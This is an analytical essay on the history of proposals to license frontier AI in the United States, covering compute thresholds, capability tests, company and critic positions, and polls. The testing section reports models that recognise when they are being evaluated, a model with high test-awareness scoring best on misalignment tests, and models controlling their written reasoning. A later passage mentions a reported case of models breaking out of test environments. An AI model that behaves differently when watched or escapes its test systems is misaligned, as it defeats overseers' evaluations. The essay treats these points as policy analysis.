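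Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that this total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. If licenses had been required only above that threshold, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without applying for one. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so its largest ones may have been above the threshold.

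*Certified Safe* expected growing investment and faster chips to carry the largest models past the threshold, and warned that better algorithms could bring the agency too many applications. By 2026, better algorithms were instead keeping many frontier models below the threshold. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心 reported that he thinks a developer could in future remain at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run, though it would still need a great deal of computing for experiments and synthetic data.

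A simple calculation shows how quickly a fixed line can lose its meaning. Suppose that better methods halve the operations needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that required 10^26 operations in October 2023 would then require an eighth as many three years later:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later (10^26 ÷ 3^3). A developer staying just under a threshold of 10^26 could then train, without a license, a model that would have taken about 2.7 × 10^27 operations with 2023 methods, or 27 times the threshold.

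Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold that would fall automatically based on how well new models performed on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. They also noticed a loophole for open models. One developer could publish the weights of a model trained with slightly fewer operations than the threshold, and another could train it further until the total exceeded it. They therefore suggested light requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

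Legislators mostly kept the fixed number. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 used it, and so did AI safety laws in California and New York. Anthropic, which had supported the California law, began recommending a threshold of 10^25 operations in June 2026. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers and thought that reasonable, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

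The lower figure would have covered GPT-4 and is close to the result of the calculation in which the requirement halves each year. But it also increases the risk of covering too many companies. The technology investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that a bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

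Sacks and Anthropic can both be right, because a license could target either dangerous abilities or the most advanced developers. If it is meant for models with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as that ability becomes cheaper, and ever smaller companies will need a license. If it is meant for the few most advanced developers, the threshold can rise with the frontier, but then older models become exempt even if they can still help make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues thought that if millions of people could afford to build dangerous models, governments might have to focus on dangerous uses and on defenses against them.

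Microsoft's plan for enforcing the license would also weaken if training a frontier model took less compute. Under the plan, datacenter operators would report runs large enough to look like frontier model training. Smaller training runs would be harder to distinguish from ordinary work, and more datacenters could host them.

Another number might do better than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. It reflects better algorithms and data, which compute does not. But it misses whatever a model gains later. 机器之心 gives the comparison on which Kaplan relied, using OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's capability index:

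| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was considerably more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss. A company would have to weaken its product or report false results to look worse on a broad capability measure. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after training.

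### What a capability threshold needs

Altman and Microsoft both preferred a threshold based on capability in the long run, and the history of the compute threshold supports their view. But measuring capability requires a test that regulators and developers accept, a standard for passing it, and a model that does not behave differently when tested.

For some dangers, the tests have improved since 2023. That year, Anderljung and colleagues found that testers mostly chose a harmful behavior and tried to get a model to produce it using improvised methods. Later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Microsoft, described a more systematic approach. Testers ask novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers have specified in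 advance which capabilities would create intolerable risks without adequate safeguards.

Even with an agreed test, somebody has to choose the pass mark. Suppose that 4 of 40 novices complete the steps without the model and 8 of 40 complete them with it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, 20 percent instead of 10, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

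The regulator has to decide how large an increase it will tolerate, how certain it must be, and what to do when a small trial is its only evidence. An inconclusive result is a reason to refuse a license, because the developer must make the case for safety, but under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it would only be another finding in a report.

Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if the model adds significantly to what people can already do without it. This is sensible, because a model that repeats a library book adds little danger. But if the comparison group can use models already on the market, each new model might pass by being only slightly more helpful than the last. After ten such models, novices could be far more capable than when testing began, even though no single model had failed. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline,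 such as what novices could do using the internet in 2023.

A test also shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Users got better results from earlier models by asking them to reason step by step, and developers improved the models further by connecting them to search engines and other tools. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that developers give intermediate versions of a model extra training before testing them, to bring out abilities that the tests might otherwise miss. A regulator would still need to repeat the tests after release, when better techniques become available.

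The remaining requirement has become harder to meet as models have improved. Unlike a drug, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested and may then behave differently. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. A model that recognizes a test will not necessarily change its behavior, but the possibility makes a good result harder to interpret.

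In 2026, for example, Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior its developer did not intend, on four models that had gone through later training together. Fable 5.2 had the best score, at 2.67, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, had the worst, at 3.19. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest on awareness of being tested, and Kaplan acknowledged that this made the evidence preliminary, 机器之心 reported. A licensing official with only these scores could not tell whether Fable behaved better because it was better trained or partly because it more often recognized the test.

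Testers can look for clues in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this method has also become less dependable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan expects the models that monitor this reasoning to improve as well. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to. Unlike a regulator that sees only an application, these evaluators could compare a model's behavior in formal tests with its behavior in ordinary work.

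## Companies and critics who opposed licensing

Some large AI companies opposed licensing in 2023. Opponents could point to the same missing tests and thresholds that troubled licensing's supporters. Nearly all the technology companies that answered the NTIA's request for comments that June accepted some regulation of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. But support for a license came mainly from OpenAI and Microsoft, while other leading developers asked for something else.

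### What the other companies asked for

Google filed its comment on 12 June 2023, the same day as OpenAI. It asked for a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, would advise the regulators that already oversee finance, health care and other fields. Google did not want a "Department of AI", whose rules it thought could not adapt to the many settings in which people use the technology. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), a repost of a CNBC story, contrasted this with Altman's call for a licensing agency. OpenAI's filing did not name an agency, so on that point the two filings were closer than the headline suggests.

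Google also took a softer position when speaking to the press than in its written comments. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, though he wanted the government to look at the technology "more holistically" and thought NIST could take the lead. A few weeks later, Google and IBM strongly opposed a single AI "super regulator" in comments to the White House, MeriTalk reported. According to Search Engine Journal, Google accepted audits and certifications as ways to show that a system is trustworthy but warned that they are hard to carry out. Google's plan had a weakness, the Washington Examiner pointed out, because NIST cannot enforce anything unless Congress gives it the power.

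Anthropic came much closer to a license. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), also written for the NTIA, proposed that developers register large training runs with the government before starting them. It suggested 10^26 operations as a plausible cutoff, a month before Anderljung and colleagues published the same figure. The registration could include the model's size, a safety plan and the procedure for halting the run. Anthropic also wanted a law requiring outside experts to try to make an advanced model misbehave before its developer could release it. If a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would stop deployment and notify regulators, and safeguards would be settled "before allowing deployment".

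The last phrase implies a power to refuse, but Anthropic did not say who would hold that power. Below the threshold, a developer would go ahead after checking that it complied with existing standards. Anthropic's summary of its recommendations does not include a license.

Anthropic was also more open than most about how little the tests could do. It wrote that many people outside the AI companies believed evaluation was more mature than it was. One test of social bias had taken seven doctoral students and a professor six months, or about 2.5 years of work, and other developers still had no working public version to run. Anthropic improved on Altman's answer to Ossoff, which had mentioned persuasion but no way to measure it, by proposing to test whether a model could significantly change the beliefs of a diverse sample of people on a given topic. It did not say how large a change would be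 too large.

Grouping licensing with weaker measures can overstate support for it. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, compares the public statements of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It counts two supporters of "licensing and/or registration", but Anthropic's entry refers only to registration. All three companies supported independent evaluation before release, but on this evidence only OpenAI had asked for a license.

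In July 2023, Meta signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments, which included testing before release but no license. Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection AI and the three companies above also signed. Meta had a strong business reason to oppose licensing, which makes its opposition plausible but doesn't show that Meta stated it. Meta promoted more open systems, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems were largely closed, had driven much of Washington's conversation about AI, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024). Microsoft's plan would apparently have prevented developers from publishing the weights of any model above the threshold.

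Smaller companies were also divided. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, told the NTIA that some existing rules already covered the technology. Imbue, a small AI developer, preferred liability. *Where are the good policy ideas?*, its analysis of the NTIA comments, argued that making companies responsible for the consequences of what they build restrains them much more than requiring audits does.

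| Company | Date | On a license | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 June 2023 | Against a "Department of AI"; Walker "not opposed" to a licensing regulator | Existing agencies, with advice from NIST; audits and certifications, with reservations |
| Anthropic | June 2023 | Not among its main recommendations | Registration of large training runs; mandatory outside testing before release; audits |
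| Meta | July 2023 | Not part of the commitments it signed | Voluntary testing before release |
| Imbue | June 2023 | Not discussed in its analysis | Liability |

Most companies that wrote to the NTIA did not build frontier models. Imbue sorted the roughly 1,450 comments and found 52 from corporations, which generally favored self-regulation and wanted any government rules to be narrow. The payroll company ADP, for example, called self-regulation or "soft law" the best approach for the near term. Twenty corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based" when discussing regulation, and Imbue was the only one of them to reject the idea. Imbue did not count how many corporations wanted licensing. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) lists independent evaluations, rules suited to each sector and a larger federal role among the points on which commenters from different groups broadly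 agreed, but it does not list licensing.

These filings are good evidence of what companies publicly preferred, because dozens of companies answered the same request under their own names at about the same time. They are weaker evidence of what a company would have refused. The NTIA had asked about audits and other kinds of accountability, so a company that didn't mention licensing may just have been answering the question. A filing can also be an opening position in a negotiation, as Walker's remark to the Post suggests.

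Motive is even harder to establish. Google stressed in its 33-page filing that new rules should not hinder Search, Gmail, Maps or Translate, all of which use AI, CMSWire reported. A company with AI in so many products has more to fear from a Department of AI than one that mainly sells access to a model. Google's position therefore fits its business, and the same is true of OpenAI, Meta and Imbue. But almost any position can be explained by self-interest, since a company that supports licensing can be accused of trying to shut out rivals and one that opposes it of trying to escape regulation. Executives may also sincerely believe in the policy that suits them. A comment to a federal agency cannot show which motive a company had, though internal documents might.

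### Regulatory capture

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a post published by AI as Normal Technology on 10 June 2023. They wrote that the lobbying for a license could be seen as regulatory capture. They argued that a few big companies already stood to make most of the money from generative AI, and that under a license only a handful would be able to build the best models. License holders would also gain power in later policy debates, they wrote, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. Marcus had also warned the senators that paperwork could keep small competitors out.

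A fixed licensing cost burdens small developers more than large ones. If an application cost $5 million in staff time and outside tests, a developer that spends $100 million on training would pay 5 percent more, while one that spends $5 million would pay twice as much and might give up.

As evidence from other fields, Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new medicine to market in the United States, and research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state licenses health care occupations. The drug figure is weaker evidence against licensing than it looks, because it covers all research and development, much of which a careful company would pay for without a regulator. It therefore doesn't show how much the approval requirement adds. The lobbying research is more relevant because it concerns existing practitioners who want the license,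 but it shows only an association, and the physicians may sometimes have been right about safety.

Supporters of licensing had an answer ready, which was to exempt everyone below a threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan's own figures help to make it. They gave Falcon as an example of a highly capable open model that was cheap to train. Its developer used 384 graphics chips for 60 days:

384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 chip-hours

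At the hourly rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10, that comes to about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Their estimate of less than $1 million assumes a price near the bottom of the range or a bulk discount. Even the higher figure is just over 2 percent of the $100 million or more that Anderljung and colleagues expected a run of 10^26 operations to cost. Falcon would have fallen far below a licensing threshold set at that level.

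The exemption is a good answer for developers who intend to stay small. It does less for a startup that wants to overtake OpenAI, the kind of competitor an established company has most reason to fear, because that startup would have to cross the threshold and apply for a license. It also does not fully protect small companies that build on other people's models. They would not need a license, but they would lose the model their product depends on if the rules stopped a larger developer from publishing its weights. Even with the exemption, the established companies would employ most of the people who know how to write the tests.

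Some supporters of licensing, however, had no AI products to protect. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, published by the Future of Life Institute, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, backed a tiered federal license similar to the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. The institute was also behind the open letter that demanded a six-month pause. Neither group could gain market share from licensing, so it was not just a scheme of the leading companies. But Congress would still have had to guard against capture, because a rule proposed in good faith can end up protecting those companies.

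### Evasion, falling costs and the wrong target

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that a license would not work. Anyone who meant harm could ignore it, so the government would have to monitor datacenters, as Microsoft had proposed. As training became cheaper, the monitoring would have to reach more computers in more countries, and would eventually require what they called "draconian surveillance measures". They offered image recognition as an example of the trend. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training a model to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44. That is a halving about every 15 months:

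7 years ÷ log₂(44) ≈ 1.28 years

At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in a little over four years and $1 million in about eight and a half. Language model costs may not fall at the same rate, so these figures are only illustrative. But if costs keep falling, more people will be able to afford to train a given model, and a license limited to the most powerful models would only delay each model's spread. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate the delay at a few years at most.

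A delay of a few years could be valuable. In 2023 the developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability first were a few well-known companies, which could not easily have ignored a federal law because they had offices, investors and customers to lose. Even two years' notice of a dangerous capability would give others time to prepare before anyone could build an equivalent model cheaply. But the delay would help only if someone used it, and none of the 2023 licensing proposals made anyone responsible for doing so. Microsoft's idea of matching a model's release to how well others could manage the risk came closest.

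Foreign developers are a harder problem for licensing. Guha and colleagues compare licensing with export controls. Governments found software so hard to track that they turned to controlling hardware, and companies then altered their products so that the rules wouldn't apply. Guha and colleagues expect demand for AI models to encourage similar evasion abroad, even if American allies adopt their own licenses.

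Critics charged that a license would be unenforceable and that it would crush competition. These charges partly conflict, because a rule that everyone ignored would not shut anyone out. Both can be true if honest startups obey and criminals do not, which is probably what critics had in mind. But the license would then still reduce the number of people who have a dangerous model. Whether that is worth the lost competition depends on how much harm the remaining few could do, and neither side had a good estimate.

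Other critics accepted that a license might be enforceable but thought it would cover the wrong thing. Supporters' favorite example was biological weapons, partly because of an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and named companies that were unlikely to screen DNA orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They also cite a smaller system, not a language model, that generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours. They argue that if the danger lies in laboratories and materials, tighter rules for those may do more good than a license for language models.

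This objection is strong against licensing the chatbots of 2023, but weaker against the license OpenAI described, which would have applied to later and more capable models. Such models might be able to explain to a novice why an experiment failed, which a Wikipedia article about a pathogen cannot do. Congress could also have adopted both licensing and rules for laboratories, since those rules would be useful either way.

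Other critics worried about ordinary harms. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that a license is not enough by itself, especially if it applies only above a certain scale of capabilities. Guha and colleagues find the opposite gap in Warren and Graham's bill, which would have licensed platforms with many users. Such a rule could have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

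Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should deploy these systems without some kind of certification. But she thought that the process should depend on what a system is for and that existing agencies should run it, the Newsio story reports. The government already did this in medicine. Guha and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024.

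Certification by use works less well when a model causes harm before anyone has put it to a particular use. In a July 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker 2026), host Kevin Frazier cited a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as evidence that models can break out of the systems in which developers test them. A hospital or banking regulator would have had no role in that incident.

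### A regulator that knows too little

Blumenthal had warned in May that companies would outwit any agency without scientific expertise, and Guha and colleagues made this risk a central objection to licensing. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI, told a House hearing in March 2023 that the government acutely needed technical talent. Federal agencies had struggled even to list their own uses of AI. Setting up a dedicated agency, criteria for applicants and standards for testing models would take months or years. A new agency would also have to take powers from existing regulators or coordinate with them, and Guha and colleagues expected turf wars like those that followed the creation of the Department of Homeland Security.

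They preferred three less ambitious steps: a system for reporting harmful incidents, government oversight of private auditors, and stronger powers for existing agencies. These would need fewer experts and would let the government learn something about the risks before it wrote stricter rules. But incident reports arrive after the harm, so they would offer little protection if the first serious incident were very large.

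Auditors also need standards to audit against. New York City tried to require bias audits of AI used in hiring, a far narrower task than judging a general-purpose model. Guha and colleagues report that the city postponed enforcement twice because so many people asked what the law required. They say that audits, registration and disclosure share many of licensing's problems. The audits that Google and Anthropic favored in 2023 would have faced those problems too.

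Supporters can reply that regulators of other dangerous industries learned as they worked. The FDA approved its first AI device in 1995 and 221 of them in 2023. It has begun to let manufacturers describe some future updates in their original application, so they don't have to apply again for each one. Its median review time for standard drug applications also fell from 2.8 years to 10.1 months by 2018, though researchers think it may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence.

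The comparison with the FDA is limited because an FDA reviewer knows which medical task a device performs and which patients it is for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, conclude that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly if Congress simply copied it. Experience would help a licensing agency, but the agency would have to make its first decisions without any, about models that developers replace every few months. Guha and colleagues suggest gaining some experience beforehand through a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision before a general rule takes effect.

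In June 2026, Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. The industry would fund the organization and a federal agency would oversee it. It would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before developers released frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and a federal commission supervises.

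Three years after rejecting a Department of AI, Google partly reversed its position and asked for a new body to oversee frontier models. Walker still wanted existing laws to govern widely used AI. He wanted the new body to identify frontier models by their capabilities, because smaller models were becoming more capable.

The proposal is a serious answer to the shortage of expertise, since the organization could pay computer scientists what companies pay them. It also makes regulatory capture more likely, because the companies would fund the organization and their representatives would sit on its governing body beside independent members. When Frazier raised the concern that big technology companies were building a "regulatory moat", Walker called it the right kind of question and said that existing bodies offered lessons about boards and incentives, but he did not propose a specific safeguard.

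Congress could instead extend Marcus's idea that companies pay for their own inspections. A public agency could charge license holders a fee and use the money to hire inspectors at market salaries, so that companies would not choose their own inspectors.

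## Why support was possible in 2023: polls, events and political contacts

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a license even though critics had raised several of these objections by June. Five conditions may explain why support was possible that year: regret over social media, public worry about AI, a run of events that kept AI in the news, private contacts in Washington, and how little companies gave up by endorsing a law that nobody had written.

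All five factors were present, but that alone doesn't show that any of them led to an endorsement. A factor could have done so only if it came first. The case that it did is stronger if the endorser gave it as a reason, and weaker if others in the same position refused to endorse a license.

### Regret over social media

Thirteen senators spoke at the May hearing. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), seven of the nine Democrats (Blumenthal, Durbin, Klobuchar, Coons, Booker, Welch and Alex Padilla of California) and two of the four Republicans (Hawley and Graham) bring up social media or Section 230. Blumenthal, Durbin, Coons, Booker and Graham called Congress's handling of social media a failure or a mistake. The count may be slightly low because it excludes Ossoff, who warned Altman about products designed to hold children's attention without naming social media, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee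 Republican, who drew her lesson from Napster, a music-sharing service that had cost artists a lot of money.

Most of them concluded that Congress should act sooner on AI than it had on online platforms. Blumenthal said Congress had an obligation to act before the risks became real. Durbin recalled that the government's instinct with online platforms had been to get out of the way, and he was not happy with the result. A week before the hearing, Democrats and Republicans on the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved four bills to regulate technology companies. The bills dealt with social media and the abuse of children, a subject that Durbin said had waited almost two decades.

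A license suits that lesson because it applies before a product can do harm. But most of the nine drew other conclusions from it. Klobuchar wanted researchers to have access to the platforms' data, and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue. Graham connected the lesson to a license most directly. He described a mother who complains to a company three times that bullies are using its app against her child, gets no response, and cannot sue after the child's death. He then listed three ordinary consumer protections (statutes, courts and agencies) and moments later asked Altman about a license. Welch wanted one agency to deal with both social media and AI.

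Regret over social media seems to have led Graham to favor a license and Welch to favor an agency, since both senators gave it as a reason. It explains why the others were in a hurry, but not why they chose a particular policy.

The same history influenced OpenAI. Congress had needed threats of subpoenas to get Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sundar Pichai to testify, whereas Altman was eager to do so, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to learn from the technology industry's mistakes. But Altman told Klobuchar that AI was different from social media and needed a different response, partly because someone using ChatGPT can check and change a text before it spreads. He had already written in 2015 that governments should regulate the most powerful AI tools.

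### What the polls measured

Ars Technica's *Poll* (2023) reported that 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, based on a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 adults from 9 to 15 May 2023. According to Daily Sabah, 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure. Concern was higher among 2020 Trump voters, at 70 percent, than among Biden voters, at 60 percent, so a Republican senator had no reason to treat this as a Democratic issue. But Reuters published the results after the hearing, so the senators could not have read them before they questioned Altman.

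Worrying about AI is not the same as wanting it licensed, but three polls in 2023 asked about something closer to licensing. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) had no outside sponsor. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) presents a survey by the polling firm SSRS, and its sponsor was arguing against the dominance of big technology companies. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI, commissioned the third poll from YouGov.

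| Poll | Dates in 2023 and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | 26–30 January; 805 adults | Favor or oppose a federal AI agency "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices" | 55% favor, 41% oppose; in favor: 70% of Democrats, 36% of Republicans |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | 18–21 July; 1,001 voters | A policy of licenses for organizations producing advanced models, safety evaluations and independent audits (the institute's summary; exact wording not in its release) | 64% support, 13% oppose |
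| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | 8–11 September; 1,006 adults | Support or oppose "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" | 62% support, 38% oppose; in support: 76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans |

Only the institute's question mentioned a license, and it combined the license with two other measures, so someone who wanted audits but no license had to accept or reject the whole package. In the same poll, 65 percent supported requiring advanced models to be shown safe before release, and 11 percent opposed it. That question didn't mention a license and the result was almost the same, so respondents may just have liked safety checks. The poll is weak evidence that Americans wanted a license in particular.

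Differences in wording affected the results a good deal. The institute's poll also found 56 percent in favor of a federal agency regulating AI and 14 percent against, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Among people who took a side, support was therefore 80 percent:

56 ÷ (56 + 14) = 0.80

Seven weeks later, a Vanderbilt poll that offered only "support" and "oppose" as answers found 62 percent support. Opinion probably did not move that far in that time. Many people probably had no firm view, and some of them chose "oppose" when they could not say they were unsure.

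Answers about trust depended just as much on the question. Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) found that in June, 83 percent of adults did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, while 15 percent did. In late July, just after companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* found that 48 percent trusted technology companies to keep their commitment to responsible development, and 71 percent wanted Congress to turn the commitments into law. Yet in June, 72 percent of adults, and 88 percent of Republicans, had not trusted the federal government to regulate AI.

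It is tempting to read the table as a change of heart among Republicans, whose support for an agency was 36 percent in January and 54 percent in September, when Hawley put his name to the framework. But Monmouth's sample included only about 217 Republicans, 27 percent of the total. Monmouth gave a margin of error of 5.7 points for the full sample, and for a group that small it is roughly twice as large:

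5.7 × √(805 ÷ 217) ≈ 11 points

Monmouth also compared the agency to the FDA, which Vanderbilt did not. Republican opinion may have shifted, but these two polls cannot establish it.

Public support for regulating AI predated ChatGPT. In a Harris poll for the research nonprofit MITRE, 82 percent of adults supported government regulation of AI. MITRE dates the interviews to 3–7 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life then rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent by early August 2023.

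Public concern then stayed near that level, at 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults. If public concern had been enough to produce a licensing law, Congress would have had the same reason to pass one in every later year. Pew reported that Republican concern weakened for a time, falling 9 points from 2023 to 50 percent in 2025, while concern among Democrats rose to 51 percent.

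No senator cited a poll on AI regulation at the May hearing, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute acknowledged that voters cared less about AI than about other issues. Public opinion made strict rules politically safe to support, but these polls don't show that it led anyone to choose licensing.

### Bills, letters and meetings

Some members of Congress had wanted a digital regulator before frontier models became a political issue. Welch told the hearing that he and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had introduced bills in 2022 to create a digital commission and would do so again. In January 2023, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote a newspaper essay proposing a separate federal agency for AI, according to The Hill's *78 percent say AI-written news articles would be a bad thing* (2023).

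Welch already wanted the agency and saw AI as another reason for it. Graham supported a license for AI first, in May, and in July he and Warren proposed one for dominant platforms. The two bills show that a technology regulator had supporters in both parties, which made it easier to propose one for AI. But Bennet and Welch proposed an agency, and an agency does not have to issue licenses.

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause. Marcus, a signatory, told the senators that about 27,000 people had signed it. Blumenthal thought stopping outright would mean "sticking our head in the sand" while adversaries moved ahead, and Booker said nobody was going to pause because AI was a race. Even Marcus thought a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems.

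A license looks moderate next to a pause, because a developer that meets the conditions can carry on. Altman used this contrast when Hawley asked him about the letter calling for a pause. The letter therefore affected the argument, but it probably did not lead Altman to support licensing, since he had already suggested it in his opening statement that morning.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic at the White House. Only two of the four companies then endorsed a license, so the meeting alone cannot explain much of the support for licensing. Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Smith told The New York Times that the two companies had coordinated their messages before the meeting, and that he and Altman gave each other feedback on drafts of memos and blog posts. Microsoft's licensing plan was therefore not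 independent evidence that the AI industry wanted a license.

Two other well-known events came too late to explain the endorsements closest to them. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by leading figures in the field. By then Altman had testified and Microsoft had published its plan. The statement could still have influenced Blumenthal and Hawley, but much of their framework dealt with present harms such as deepfakes, discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

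Schumer held the first of his closed-door AI Insight Forums on 13 September, five days after the senators announced the framework. Altman, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang attended, along with labor leaders and civil society groups, OODA Loop reported. Hawley called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). He was already sponsoring the licensing proposal, so he supported licensing while criticizing the executives who had asked for it.

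### Altman's meetings in Washington

The New York Times reported that by early June, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress. He answered questions at an off-the-record breakfast for lawmakers in January and hosted Lieu at OpenAI's offices in March. During the White House trip in early May, he talked with Schumer about regulation and China.

The busiest two days began on the evening of 15 May, the day before the hearing. Lieu and Mike Johnson, the Louisiana Republican who later became House speaker, hosted a dinner at the Capitol for Altman and 60 House members. Altman demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours and asked it for a bill to name a post office after Lieu. The next day he testified, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on security risks, and had dinner with more than a dozen senators at the invitation of Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Kevin McCarthy,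 then House speaker, attended a separate event with Altman that afternoon, according to a CNBC story reposted by Newsio (2023).

Members of Congress were also looking for people to teach them about AI. McCarthy had taken members to MIT for a crash course and said he would continue "to make sure we educate everybody on it", according to Goba (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*. Altman was good at teaching them. Fung (2023), reporting for CNN, wrote that he had achieved within hours what other technology executives had struggled for years to do. *The law firm acting as OpenAI's sherpa in Washington* cited two people with knowledge of the work, who said that the law firm DLA Piper had been advising Altman since at least that spring on how to testify and win over lawmakers.

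The hearing transcript has some direct evidence that these contacts mattered. Blumenthal thanked Altman and IBM's Montgomery for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". Booker told Altman that he believed in his values "from our conversations". These private meetings seem to have contributed to both senators' friendliness at the hearing.

There is much less evidence that the meetings produced support for a license. IBM had also met senators privately, but Montgomery still could not persuade Graham that existing agencies were enough. Hawley told The New York Times that senators should not be "too laudatory" of OpenAI yet, and three months later he endorsed a stricter threshold than OpenAI had asked for. Johnson, who co-hosted the dinner, thought in 2026 that the companies could regulate themselves.

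Meeting records show who had access but seldom what they asked for. Altman's access still gave him an advantage that critics of licensing lacked. Lawmakers were learning about AI from him, and the rules would cover his company. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told the newspaper that Altman was a stakeholder as well as an expert and that his proposals could benefit established companies.

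### Funded fellows and an unpublished plan

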